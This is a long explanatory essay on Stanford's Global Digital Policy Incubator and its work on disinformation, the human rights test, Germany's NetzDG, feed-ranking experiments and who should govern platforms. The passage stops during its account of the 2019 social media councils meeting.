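# Stanford's Global Digital Policy Incubator on Disinformation, Elections and Platform Governance

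## What the Incubator is and what it has done on disinformation

The Global Digital Policy Incubator (GDPi) is a small programme at Stanford University that applies international human rights law to digital policy. It opened in 2017, a year after Russian interference in the US presidential election made online falsehood a problem for governments. Much of its early work dealt with that problem, particularly how to limit disinformation without enabling censorship by governments or companies. Eileen Donahoe, a lawyer and former diplomat, co-founded the programme and directed it until 2023. Larry Diamond, a Stanford political scientist who studies democracy, is its principal investigator. The programme's *GDPI People* page lists only one other member, the internet policy researcher Charles Mok.

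In its mission statement, the Global Digital Policy Incubator (GDPi) calls itself a "collaboration hub" for governments, technology companies, diplomats, international organisations, academics and civil society. It aims to work out with these groups what existing human rights law requires online, and to turn the answers into policies that governments and companies can use. GDPi has no regulatory power, so it works by holding meetings and publishing the resulting conference reports, policy proposals, essays and podcasts. It also helps to train activists through the Digital Tech Camp, which it runs with the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law. By September 2023, the camp had taught 86 people from 51 countries about surveillance, disinformation and internet regulation.

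GDPi grew out of an older, more hopeful programme. In 2009 Diamond started the Program on Liberation Technology at Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL) to study how technology had helped democracy advance. CDDRL's *Hub for global digital policy launches at Stanford* presents GDPi as its successor, with more emphasis on policy and four areas of work: digital rights, digital security, governance based on artificial intelligence, and cross-border internet governance. In the announcement, Diamond gives as much space to the growing dangers to rights and security as to the new possibilities.

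### One false post

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. For example, a man might write in a neighbourhood Facebook group that Tuesday's election has moved to Wednesday, knowing this is false and hoping that some of his neighbours will miss the vote. A neighbour who believes him and passes the news on is spreading misinformation, which is the same kind of content spread without that intent.

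The use of "disinformation" and "misinformation" varies, even within GDPi's own material. At the programme's launch, the historian Timothy Garton Ash defined disinformation as falsehood spread maliciously for political reasons, and misinformation as falsehood spread maliciously for other reasons. Under these definitions, a neighbour who shares a falsehood believing it is true is spreading neither.

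Facebook can delete the post, label it with the correct date, restrict it, or show it to fewer people, all of which are forms of content moderation. Before anyone at the company looks at the post, a ranking algorithm has already determined which users see it and where it appears in their feeds. If the algorithm ranks posts higher when they attract comments, forty alarmed replies, including those that say the date is wrong, will put the false date in more feeds. Platform governance is the wider term for the rules and institutions, public and private, that control how platforms treat speech and users. Here it would include Facebook's policy on election falsehoods, any national law against deceiving voters, and any outside body that can review what Facebook did.

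### The human rights test

To judge such measures, GDPi starts with Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty. The article protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, with no general exception for untrue ideas. But it allows states to restrict expression if they meet three conditions.

- The restriction must be lawful: it needs a basis in a law clear enough for people to know what they may not say.
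- It must serve a legitimate aim from a closed list, which consists of the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals.
- It must be necessary and proportionate. It has to help achieve the aim, no milder measure may do the job as well, and the cost to speech must not be excessive.

A law that required platforms to take down the false polling date could pass the test. If it forbade knowingly false statements about when, where or how to vote, it would be narrow, and people could tell in advance what it covered. A law against "fake news" would probably fail this first step, since nobody could say beforehand what counted. The polling-date law also has a legitimate aim, because the post threatens other people's right to vote.

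The third condition is the hardest to apply. If the post appears three weeks before the election and has nine readers, a label with the correct date would probably be enough, and deletion looks excessive. If it appears on Monday night and is spreading fast, a correction may reach people only after the polls have closed, and the case for removal is much stronger. In either case, the test would not justify closing the whole neighbourhood group or deleting a post that merely calls the election unfair. A false polling date is also unusually easy to identify, because anyone can look up the correct one. Most political disinformation mixes fact, opinion and insinuation, and moderators have no official source to check it against.

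The Covenant binds states, not companies such as Facebook. The Global Digital Policy Incubator's (2017) launch report treats as an open question how companies' terms of service should relate to Article 19 or to the First Amendment of the US Constitution. In an annex to the report, Larry Kramer, then president of the Hewlett Foundation, complained that companies cite the First Amendment as if it governed them. It limits only government, and Kramer thought it might be too strict a standard for private firms. The report itself holds that democratic values are fixed but that older statements of them, such as the US Bill of Rights and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, need restating for digital conditions.

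### Donahoe's career and the programme's two homes

The emphasis on human rights law follows from Donahoe's career. After working as a technology litigator in Silicon Valley, she served as the first US ambassador to the UN Human Rights Council from 2010 to 2013. She then directed global affairs at Human Rights Watch, where her work included digital rights and internet governance, before moving to Stanford to run GDPi. In September 2023 she took leave to become the State Department's first Special Envoy and Coordinator for Digital Freedom, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Eileen Donahoe Appointed by White House as Inaugural Special Envoy* (2023). She did not return as director, and the institute's *Eileen Donahoe* page now lists her as an affiliated scholar.

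She has held many other positions, and readers can easily mistake her work in them for GDPi's. She served on the Transatlantic Commission on Election Integrity, which, like the Kofi Annan Commission, was an international body with members from well beyond Stanford. The OECD's *Eileen Donahoe* profile also lists seats on a Microsoft advisory board for human rights and on the advisory council of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an organisation that large platforms founded. Those last two roles are relevant to her essays on what platforms owe the public.

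GDPi began at CDDRL. In June 2019 it became one of the four founding programmes of the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. It was still there in April 2022 but has since returned to CDDRL. The Global Digital Policy Incubator's older mission statement, *Our Mission*, differs from the current one only in the host's name and a few words of phrasing.

### The public record, 2017 to 2022

The first entry is only partly GDPi's. CDDRL and the National Democratic Institute (NDI), a US organisation that supports democratic institutions abroad, organised a Digital Disinformation Forum at Stanford on 26 and 27 June 2017. It was part of #DisinfoWeek, a series of events in London, California and Washington. NDI's *#DisinfoWeek Sparks Collaboration to Address Impact of Digital Disinformation on Democracy* (2017) reports 110 participants from 13 countries, including representatives of the most popular platforms.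 Much of the discussion concerned social bots, programs that post automatically and can make a few operators look like a crowd. NDI's list of hosts does not include GDPi, which had not yet held its public launch. GDPi's part is a retrospective essay by Donahoe, which appears in its *What's New?* list.

The Global Digital Policy Incubator launched on 6 October 2017 at a conference with seventeen panellists and, according to its *GDPI Launch Conference Report*, more than six hundred participants. The report is the best record of what the programme set out to do, mainly because the panellists disagreed with each other.

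The opening panel asked what happens when free expression conflicts with democracy. Garton Ash listed ten challenges to public debate. The first was quantity, with billions of items in some 200 languages. Another was the tension between virality and veracity, because an algorithm that favours what spreads over what is true will leave citizens badly informed. Panellists warned against Germany's new Network Enforcement Act, under which platforms faced steep fines if they failed to remove "clearly unlawful" speech within 24 hours. Several preferred that platforms regulate themselves, but conceded that the scale of the task made this hard.

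A second panel discussed the use of information as a weapon. Its members agreed that foreign propaganda was a grave threat but disagreed about the cause. Some held that removing bots would not be enough, because partisan hatred and distrust of institutions had made Americans ready to believe the propaganda. They also disagreed about remedies. Some panellists wanted to let companies and government agencies hack their attackers back, while others preferred stronger security standards. Someone proposed a digital Geneva Convention to protect civilians, but others replied that the states most likely to attack civilians would be the least likely to comply.

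On the panel about platforms, company representatives disagreed with almost everyone else. Speakers from academia, civil society and government said that the companies had done too little about falsehoods. The companies replied that heavier responsibility would lead them to protect themselves from liability by deleting too much. In answer to Garton Ash's point about virality, they said that if governments made platforms put truth before speed, the delay could silence people trying to report human rights abuses as they happened. That is a real drawback, but it is a stronger objection to checking posts before publication than to changing how widely a feed spreads them afterwards. The panel reached no consensus. Agreement is so hard because the free speech tradition, as the report summarizes it, accepts that bad speech exists and rests on the idea that "there are no good rule-makers".

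Hillary Clinton, who had lost the presidential election eleven months earlier, gave the keynote. She said the campaign had revealed "a darker side of the intersection between technology and democracy" (Stanford News, 2017). Her five recommendations leaned towards national security and election law. She wanted the United States to treat a cyber-attack by a foreign state as an act of war, respond more harshly to Russia, hold online political advertising to the same standards as television advertising, set up an independent commission on 2016 with subpoena power, and teach young people to weigh evidence. Only the advertising rules and a demand for a full account from the platforms dealt directly with how platforms operate.

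Six weeks later, on 15 November 2017, GDPi hosted the first West Coast launch of *Freedom on the Net*, the annual survey of internet freedom by the US organisation Freedom House. The event widened the discussion beyond Russia and 2016. The Global Digital Policy Incubator's *Freedom House, Freedom on the Net 2017 Report Launch* (2017) reports that governments were manipulating online content, in some cases with bots and paid commenters, and that only 23 per cent of internet users lived in countries where the internet was free. These findings matter for any proposal to let governments decide what is false, since many governments produce disinformation themselves. GDPi also lists a recap of the 2018 launch. Donahoe spoke at the 2024 launch too, but as State Department envoy.

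In the following years, the Incubator produced a joint report on free expression with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and held a conference on social media councils. It also worked increasingly on artificial intelligence and on digital authoritarianism, which is governments' use of digital technology to censor, monitor and control people.

GDPi's list also includes Barack Obama's speech on disinformation, delivered at Stanford on 21 April 2022, but the Cyber Policy Center and the Obama Foundation hosted the event. GDPi, then one of the Center's programmes, contributed two participants. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Challenges to Democracy in the Digital Information Realm* (2022) lists Donahoe as moderator of the panel on digital authoritarianism and Diamond as a speaker on one about trust. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Barack Obama Addresses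 the Intersection of Online Disinformation, Regulation and Democracy* (2022) reports that Obama told an audience of more than 600, with over 250,000 watching online, that feeds reward the loudest and angriest voices and that "regulation has to be part of the answer". Diamond made a similar point about feeds, saying that the problem went beyond the falsehoods themselves to "the propulsion of it in a deliberate way as part of profit logic", according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Panelists at Obama Event Discuss Threats to Democracy in Digital Realm* (2022).

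### The other Stanford programme

Readers who associate Stanford with disinformation are probably thinking of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a sister programme of GDPi at the Cyber Policy Center from June 2019. GDPi debated what the rules for platforms should be, while the Observatory collected posts and accounts and tried to find out who was behind them, what they were doing and whether anyone was paying attention.

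Its best-known project was the Election Integrity Partnership, which it ran with three other organisations. For the 2020 US election, the partnership analysed 22 million tweets and identified 2,890 tweet URLs that might break Twitter's rules. It passed its findings to the platforms. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Background on the SIO's Projects on Social Media*, written to answer accusations of censorship, stresses that the partnership could not remove or label anything.

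The Observatory also studied networks of fake accounts that platforms had already taken down. Renée DiResta, its former research manager, counts more than 70 such analyses between 2019 and 2024. One covered six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that had targeted the 2022 US midterm elections. The networks produced 705,864 tweets, 84 per cent of which received no likes. DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". GDPi's listed output includes no similar measurements, so its claims about the harm disinformation does have to rest on other people's data.

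The Observatory's election work ended in 2024, after lawsuits and congressional investigations. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that the eight-person team was winding down and would not study future elections. DiResta blames political pressure. Jackson (2024), in *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*, mostly blames Stanford for giving in to that pressure, but notes that the university said the work might continue in some form.

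### From disinformation to cables

GDPi continued, but its subject changed. The *What's New?* list runs roughly from newest to oldest. Of the 34 entries above Obama's speech, 30 name Charles Mok, and none has "disinformation" or "election" in its title. Mok's entries already dominated the list around October 2022, when Elon Musk bought Twitter. That was almost a year before Donahoe left for the State Department, so her departure alone does not explain the change.

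Mok co-founded one of Hong Kong's first internet service providers and represented the information technology sector in its legislature from 2012 to 2020. Much of his writing concerns Hong Kong's shrinking internet freedom, Chinese technology policy and the physical network that keeps Taiwan online. In *The Most Critical Resilience Questions of Them All*, Mok and Huang (2024) discuss Taiwan's undersea cables in terms of whether the island could withstand and recover from interference or a blockade. Their longer paper, summarised in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Strengthening Taiwan's Critical Digital Lifeline*, recommends better governance, more investment and international cooperation. The newest items on CDDRL's *Charles Mok* page are two pieces on AI laws in Taiwan and South Korea from February 2026 and another on undersea cables from June.

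This work is about whether people can get online at all, which comes before any question of what they read there. Mok's pieces on platform ownership are closer to the older theme. He has argued that Musk's purchase of Twitter was a national security concern, and has written about Donald Trump's conflict of interest over a sale of TikTok. An owner can change both the moderation rules and the ranking algorithm, so who owns a platform is also a question of platform governance. But GDPi's own case on what to do about the false post in the neighbourhood group is still in the essays that Donahoe published in 2017.

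## Remove falsehoods or change how feeds rank them

In a 2017 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Donahoe argued that Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, could do democracy more damage than the speech it was meant to stop. The law, which Germany's parliament approved that summer, fines platforms that don't remove specified content. Panellists at GDPi's launch also criticised it. Donahoe's essay was titled *Protecting Democracy from Online Disinformation Requires Better Algorithms, Not Censorship*.

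She took the threat of digital disinformation seriously, arguing that it moves so fast and so easily across borders that it differs in kind from older propaganda. In her December 2017 essay for the US magazine The American Interest, *Don’t Undermine Democratic Values in the Name of Democracy*, she conceded that answering bad speech with more speech "just won't cut it" online. Her objection to the remedy has four premises.

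1. Removal laws make companies the judges of speech. Whether a post is criminal is a question for a court, and the NetzDG gives it to a platform's staff.
2. Fines push those judges in one direction. A platform that leaves a criminal post up risks a penalty of up to €50 million, so it will delete flagged posts when in doubt, including lawful ones.
3. Platforms can let anyone publish because the law limits their liability for what users post. A removal law erodes that limit.
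4. Autocrats will copy the law and point to a democracy as their model.

She concludes that Germany "got the target wrong". Platforms should take down criminal speech when a court orders it, and should otherwise carry no liability for what users post. But they should be liable for whatever their own software promotes in order to "monetize attention". The December essay adds the underlying distinction between a post that is merely on Facebook and one that an algorithm has pushed to the top of the feed. In the case of the false polling date, the man in the neighbourhood group would be responsible for writing it, and Facebook would be responsible for showing it to people who had not looked for it.

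Her proposal is much shorter than her criticism. She asks companies and governments to design algorithms that "simultaneously optimize for freedom, security, and democratic accountability". Neither essay defines those aims precisely enough for software to optimise them. Donahoe does not say how to trade them off when they conflict, who should check the result, or what should happen to a company that fails. She also leaves open whether a feed should demote a falsehood because it is false or only stop rewarding it for attracting attention. She may not always mean software by "algorithm", since she also writes that governments need "better algorithms" to defend democratic values, which sounds more like a call for better policy.

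If governments help to design feeds, they gain a say in what citizens see, and an autocrat could copy that arrangement as easily as a deletion deadline. The December essay asks policymakers to adopt a "do no harm" mentality and to consider what happens when other countries replicate their policies, but Donahoe does not apply that test to her own proposal.

### The case for the German law

The NetzDG was narrower than much of the criticism implied. The Future of Free Speech (2023), a think tank, points out that it applied only to content that was already a crime under the German Criminal Code, on networks with more than two million users in Germany. The law did not make lying an offence. The list of crimes in the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's *Draft Act improving law enforcement on social networks* (2017) includes incitement to hatred, insult and defamation, but not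 the separate German offence of deceiving voters, so the law probably would not have covered the false polling date. This weakens the essay's treatment of the NetzDG as a law about disinformation, although the ministry encouraged that reading by describing the fight against "fake news" as a priority.

After a user complained, a platform had 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful content and generally seven days to remove other unlawful content. The basic maximum fine was €5 million. ARTICLE 19 (2017), a free expression organisation, explained that German law allowed the authorities to multiply this by ten. Donahoe's figure of €50 million comes from that calculation.

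The ministry's main reason for the law was that voluntary cooperation had not been enough. In 2015 it set up a task force with the companies, which agreed to review most reported posts within 24 hours and delete the illegal ones. In early 2017 the youth protection body jugendschutz.net tested how the companies responded to complaints from ordinary users. YouTube deleted criminal content in 90 per cent of cases, Facebook in 39 per cent and Twitter in 1 per cent. YouTube's result suggests that the task was feasible. German officials have also argued that abuse drives people out of public debate, so leaving it up can also suppress speech.

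The ministry expected at least 500,000 complaints a year. Under Donahoe's alternative, which requires a court order before each removal, most of those posts would stay up until a court ruled, and a threat or false accusation can do harm within hours.

The state still had some role in judging content. Under the draft, the authorities had to get a court to rule that content was unlawful before they could fine a platform for leaving it up. The Counter Extremism Project, a group that campaigns against extremism online, describes the fines as penalties for systemic failure to delete illegal content, so one honest mistake would not lead to a €50 million fine.

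These are good answers to the charge that Germany privatised its courts, but weaker answers to the point about incentives. The draft's list of finable failures covers poor complaints procedures, missing reports and inadequate staff training, but not the deletion of lawful posts. Because courts would review only the fines, they would never consider those deletions. A platform that removed a rude but legal post about a politician would risk annoying the user, but would not risk a fine under the Act.

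### Excessive removal and copying abroad

The law took full effect in January 2018, and the platforms' first reports did not suggest that they were removing posts in a panic. Twitter found reason to act on only about 11 per cent of the content that users reported, according to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin. Supporters of the law found such figures reassuring. But a low removal rate cannot show that the removed posts were illegal. If nearly all the complaints were groundless, Twitter could still have acted on far too many posts.

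To settle the matter, someone has to read a large sample of deleted posts and decide which were lawful. *Evaluation des NetzDG* (Eifert, von Landenberg-Roberg and colleagues, 2020), the official evaluation for the justice ministry, concluded that without such a review, systematic excessive removal remained mere speculation. The FDP-Fraktion (2021), the liberal party's group in the German parliament, quotes that finding alongside the government's statement that it saw no signs of the problem. The two claims differ, because a government that lacks the data to detect excessive removal will see no signs of it whether or not it is happening. The reports are also hard to interpret because platforms generally check a flagged post against their own rules first, so a deletion that the law prompted may count as the company's own decision. Donahoe's prediction has therefore been neither proven nor refuted.

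*New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate* reports that the law had little perceived effect on how common or visible hate speech was, and recommends that governments regulate the design of platforms instead. This is close to Donahoe's conclusion, but the paper's objection is that the law did too little. An article in *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, reports that incitement moved to services outside the law's scope, such as the Russian network VK and the messaging service Telegram.

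Donahoe had an example of copying within two weeks of the German vote. By then, the Russian parliament was considering a bill that repeatedly cited the NetzDG as its model and gave platforms 24 hours to remove vaguely defined "illegal" content. Mchangama and Alkiviadou, two free speech researchers, later called the German law "a prototype for internet censorship in authoritarian states". Explicit references in a bill are good evidence that a government finds the German example useful as cover, but much weaker evidence that it would have censored less without it. Russia already had many ways to silence critics in 2017.

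Democracies also borrowed from the NetzDG, though not always the part Donahoe disliked most. The Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, says the NetzDG helped inspire French regulators. It describes a 2018 French law against disinformation that applies in the three months before an election and gives a judge 48 hours to decide whether a piece of content is false. A later French bill on online hatred required platforms to delete illegal content, but France's Constitutional Council struck out its deadlines in 2020, a safeguard that a Russian copy would not face.

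The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, has displaced the German regime. Germany repealed most of the NetzDG that May, including its fixed deadlines of 24 hours and seven days. A platform that learns of illegal content must now act "expeditiously" or risk losing its protection from liability. It must also give users reasons when it restricts their posts, and large platforms must offer an appeal. Those duties partly meet the objection about incentives, because someone whose lawful post is removed can now contest the decision, although the company still makes that decision first.

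### How a feed scores a post

Donahoe's alternative depends on how ranking works, which neither essay explains. When a user opens the app, the software gathers posts from friends, groups, followed accounts and often strangers. It uses past behaviour to estimate how likely the user is to like, comment on or share each post. It then multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results for each post, and sorts the posts by their totals.

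Suppose the weights are 1 for a like, 10 for a comment and 20 for a share. For one member of the neighbourhood group, the software predicts a 2 per cent chance of liking the post with the false polling date, a 12 per cent chance of commenting on it and a 4 per cent chance of sharing it. The post's score is 0.02 × 1 + 0.12 × 10 + 0.04 × 20 = 2.02. The table compares this post with two others. All the figures are invented.

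| Post | Like | Comment | Share | Report as false | Score with original weights | Score with comment = 1, share = 5 | Same, with report = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False polling date | 2% | 12% | 4% | 10% | 2.02 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Lost dog | 20% | 5% | 3% | 0% | 1.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Election office reminder | 10% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

With the original weights, the post with the false date ranks first and the election office's post with the correct date ranks last. Lowering the weights for comments and shares moves the lost dog post to the top, but the false post still ranks above the correct one. It drops to the bottom only when the company also subtracts points from posts that users are likely to report as false. Even then it stays up, and anyone who scrolls far enough or visits the group will find it.

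Lowering the weights for comments and shares requires no judgment about what is true, but it will also demote accurate posts that start a lively argument. Penalising posts that users are likely to report does require a judgment about truth, which the company takes from its users, and an organised group could abuse the penalty by reporting accurate posts. So a company that ranks posts instead of removing them still has to decide what is false, or let somebody else decide. But its mistakes do less harm, because people can still find a true post that it wrongly demotes.

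### What experiments on feeds have found

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of ranking during the 2020 US election. Consenting Facebook and Instagram users, more than 20,000 on each platform, received either their usual feed or one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, users with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and, on both platforms, more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* summarises two companion experiments in which attitudes also did not change, one reducing reshared posts and the other reducing posts from like-minded sources.

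For some years this was the best evidence available, and it counted against blaming the algorithm. It also counts against the simplest version of Donahoe's remedy, a chronological feed without engagement weights, which in this case left users with more dubious content than before.

Newer work on X suggests that switching the algorithm off can miss the effects of switching it on. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 US users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one barely changed, as on Facebook. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on policy and current events, by about 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely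 to find the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change.

The likely explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Users who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, and people who leave the algorithmic feed keep following the accounts they found there. This would also explain why the Facebook and Instagram study found no effect. One weakness of the comparison is that only 24 per cent of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, all by choice, and they may differ from other users in ways the study could not measure.

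*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing what Donahoe had asked for. The study left the algorithm on but changed how posts were ranked. For ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 users of X ran a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged any post with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some users and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

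*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that users who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a scale of 0 to 100, while those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. The team equates these small shifts with roughly three years of change in American partisan hostility. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. Users also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but that effect had faded by the final survey. The changes had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, which weakens the argument that a calmer feed would lose platforms too much revenue.

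The studies support a modest version of the claim that platforms should focus on ranking. What a feed promotes can shift political attitudes within weeks, by small amounts, and a targeted change reduced hostility more than removing the algorithm did. But none of these results shows that people came to believe fewer falsehoods. A friendly post can still give a false polling date, so reducing hostility does not necessarily reduce falsehoods. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people only the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts or grows.

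### The charge of hidden censorship

Users can usually tell when Facebook deletes their post, but if Facebook moves it from third place to three-hundredth, they see only that nobody replied. A Hoover Institution paper on the NetzDG warns that platforms can make speech "imperceptible before there can be any debate about the content". The experiment on X shows how easily this could happen. The extension cut users' exposure to flagged posts by 91 per cent compared with the control group, yet 74 per cent of all participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

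Platforms already demote material on a large scale, including legitimate news. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts from news organisations appeared 58 per cent less often in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological one, while the average algorithmic-feed post had nearly five times as many likes. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports a similar loss for news on Facebook. Companies that can demote news to keep people entertained can also do so for other reasons.

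Defenders of demotion reply that no feed is neutral. Some post has to come last, and even a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. On this view, critics should object to secrecy, and companies should have to explain how they rank posts. interface's *Regulatory reactions to disinformation* called a draft German media treaty promising because it would require platforms to explain their sorting algorithms. The Digital Services Act has since gone further, requiring platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommendations and to give users reasons when demoting posts for breaking the law or platform rules. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling.

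Disclosure works better when a platform deliberately demotes a post than when the post simply ranks below others. A platform can tell an author that it has penalised a post as false, but notifying everyone whose post was outranked would be impractical. Publishing the ranking weights in full would also let propagandists read them.

User choice has its own limits. X already offered a chronological feed in 2023, but 76 per cent of the participants in the study by Gauthier and colleagues were using the default algorithm. Those who switched it off kept following the accounts it had led them to. The browser extension is a more promising kind of choice. The University of Washington's *Study shows feed reordering can lower partisan hostility without removing posts* (2026) stresses that the extension removes nothing and needs no cooperation from the platform. Nobody is censoring a person who installs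 such a tool to bury partisan abuse, but a government that orders the same change for everybody is restricting expression and has to pass the Article 19 test. Demotion should pass more easily than deletion because it is milder, but only if people can find out that it has happened.

### From feeds to AI models

In the experiment on X, a language model determined which posts were hostile enough to demote, so the feed's political standards depended on the model's. Donahoe's interests have also shifted towards the standards of AI systems. Her biography at the Freeman Spogli Institute lists "technical methods for aligning AI with democratic norms and standards" among current research priorities. In 2017 she asked for much the same thing for feeds.

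The biography cites no published result from this research. The closest Stanford work is by Piccardi and colleagues, who list no affiliation with GDPi. They had to define democratic values precisely enough for software to apply them, which Donahoe's essays did not do. They took their eight features from earlier research on threats to American democracy, but chose the threshold of four themselves. A different threshold would have changed which posts were moved down the feed.

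## Who should set the rules for platforms

The researchers who reordered feeds on X chose what to demote for a small group of volunteers, but whoever makes that choice for Facebook makes it for billions of people. GDPi's work offers three options for who should decide, which are the companies, an independent council, or democratic governments acting together. Donahoe argued for all three options between 2018 and 2021. They are partly compatible, since a company can write rules that a council reviews and a government requires the company to disclose, but they conflict if the company refuses to moderate as the others would like.

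### The companies

By the summer of 2020 both main US parties were threatening the platforms, for opposite reasons. In May President Trump signed an executive order in which he complained about Twitter's labels on his tweets and compared platforms to a public square. In June Joe Biden, his presumptive opponent, called on Facebook to do more against election disinformation. Members of both parties wanted to revoke Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Donahoe responded in July with an essay in The American Interest, *The Rights and Responsibilities of Internet Platforms* (2020). She argued that revoking the law would help neither party, because even without it no one would have grounds to sue a platform for removing political disinformation or for leaving it up.

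Her own case starts from the premise that platforms have free expression rights too. She made six suggestions.

1. Users' free expression includes the freedom to receive information and form opinions, as well as to speak. Disinformation can damage those freedoms, so a commitment to free expression is a reason to fight it.
2. Platforms should openly commit themselves to protecting democracy and the right to vote, as an expression of their own values.
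3. A platform's rules are its own speech, and so are its decisions to promote, demote, label or rank posts. It should use these powers in the public interest and much more transparently.
4. Platforms should consider the interests of citizens in general as well as users, because an election is the most important way in which citizens express their will.
5. Platforms should not apply the First Amendment selectively, least of all only to politicians' posts. They should follow human rights law, including Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects democratic participation.
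6. Governments should set up ways for the public to check how platforms apply their rules and what they promote. They should not threaten platforms that protect elections.

In August she restated the argument as seven principles in *Internet platforms should exercise their own free expression to protect democracy*, published in The Hill. She added that users, including elected officials, have no right to have an algorithm promote their posts.

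This works well for the false polling date. Facebook can delete the post because it values voting, and the neighbours lose nothing they had an interest in hearing. It is harder to apply to the tweets that started the quarrel, in which Trump claimed that postal ballots lead to fraud. Twitter left those up with a fact-check label, which Donahoe describes as Twitter's own speech, not censorship. She also cites a Gallup and Knight Foundation poll in which 81 per cent of Americans wanted platforms to remove intentionally misleading claims about elections. But the finding does not show whom those people would trust to decide which claims were intentionally misleading.

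The essays are in tension with what Donahoe wrote in 2017. She had objected to the German law because it made companies the judges of speech, but in the essays she urged companies to take on much of that role voluntarily. The lack of state compulsion is an important legal difference, though it may not matter to a user whose lawful post disappears. Her positions on ranking conflict more sharply. In 2017 she wanted platforms to be liable for what their software promotes, but in 2020 she argued that promotion is the platform's own protected speech, which would make that liability much harder to impose in the United States.

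### Moody v. NetChoice and Meta's reversal

Four years later the US Supreme Court supported much of her premise. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting large platforms' power to remove or demote posts, and NetChoice, a technology trade association, challenged them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (July 2024), all nine justices agreed to send the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, added that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, and that a state may not override those choices merely to achieve a better balance of views. Justice Samuel Alito regarded this guidance as non-binding.

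The most important question for Donahoe's 2017 proposal is whether a feed's ranking is speech when its algorithm responds only to users' behaviour, without any content standards of the company's own. Kagan's majority opinion left this open. A feed that promotes the false polling date only because forty neighbours commented on it comes close to this case. If courts decide that such ranking is not speech, Congress would have more room to create the liability Donahoe wanted in 2017 without restricting the editorial freedom she defended in 2020. But most feeds mix predictions about users with company policy, so judges would struggle to separate the two.

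Platforms' freedom to moderate also allows them to moderate less. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook's parent company Meta, announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States. Until then, independent organisations had rated posts, and Meta had shown those rated false to fewer people. Meta replaced this system with Community Notes, which users write and which appear only if raters who normally disagree with each other find them helpful. It also relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Zuckerberg described the changes as a return to free expression, saying that fact-checkers had been politically biased and that moderation had produced too many mistakes.

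By Donahoe's reasoning, Meta was within its rights but failed in its responsibilities. Her essays offer little remedy beyond transparency and the hope that companies will "have the guts to be judged" by users and the public. Her account of 2020 gives some idea of how such judgment works in practice, since Facebook agreed to label politicians' posts just as an advertisers' boycott was taking hold. In 2025 the pressure came from the other side, from Trump, who had threatened Zuckerberg with prison and was about to return to office. When a reporter asked Trump whether Meta was responding to his threats, he replied, "Probably," and a company in that position is not simply expressing its own values.

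### The case for a council

GDPi had been looking at an alternative since 2018, when it and the Centre for International Governance Innovation published the special report *Governance Innovation for a Connected World*. Democracy Digest highlighted the report's warning that recent uses of social media were creating "a perception of crisis for the world's democracies".

The report argues more broadly for multistakeholder governance, in which companies, civil society, governments and experts make decisions together. Two contributors, Strickling and Hill, set out the conditions, which ARTICLE 19's *The Social Media Councils* (2019) summarises. Participants must make the decisions, not just advise on them. The process must be open to a broad range of groups, the public must have access to documents, and decisions must rest on consensus. Strickling and Hill thought this method especially suitable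 for technology that changes quickly and crosses borders. The method's weakness is that consensus gives every participant a veto, including a platform that would lose money from a proposed rule.

Social media councils were an attempt to apply the method to content moderation. ARTICLE 19 proposed them in March 2018, drawing on the press councils that hear complaints against newspapers in many countries. David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, endorsed the idea a month later. On 1 and 2 February 2019, Kaye, GDPi and ARTICLE 19 held a working meeting at Stanford with academics, civil society groups, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. They published the results as *Social Media Councils: From Concept to Reality*.

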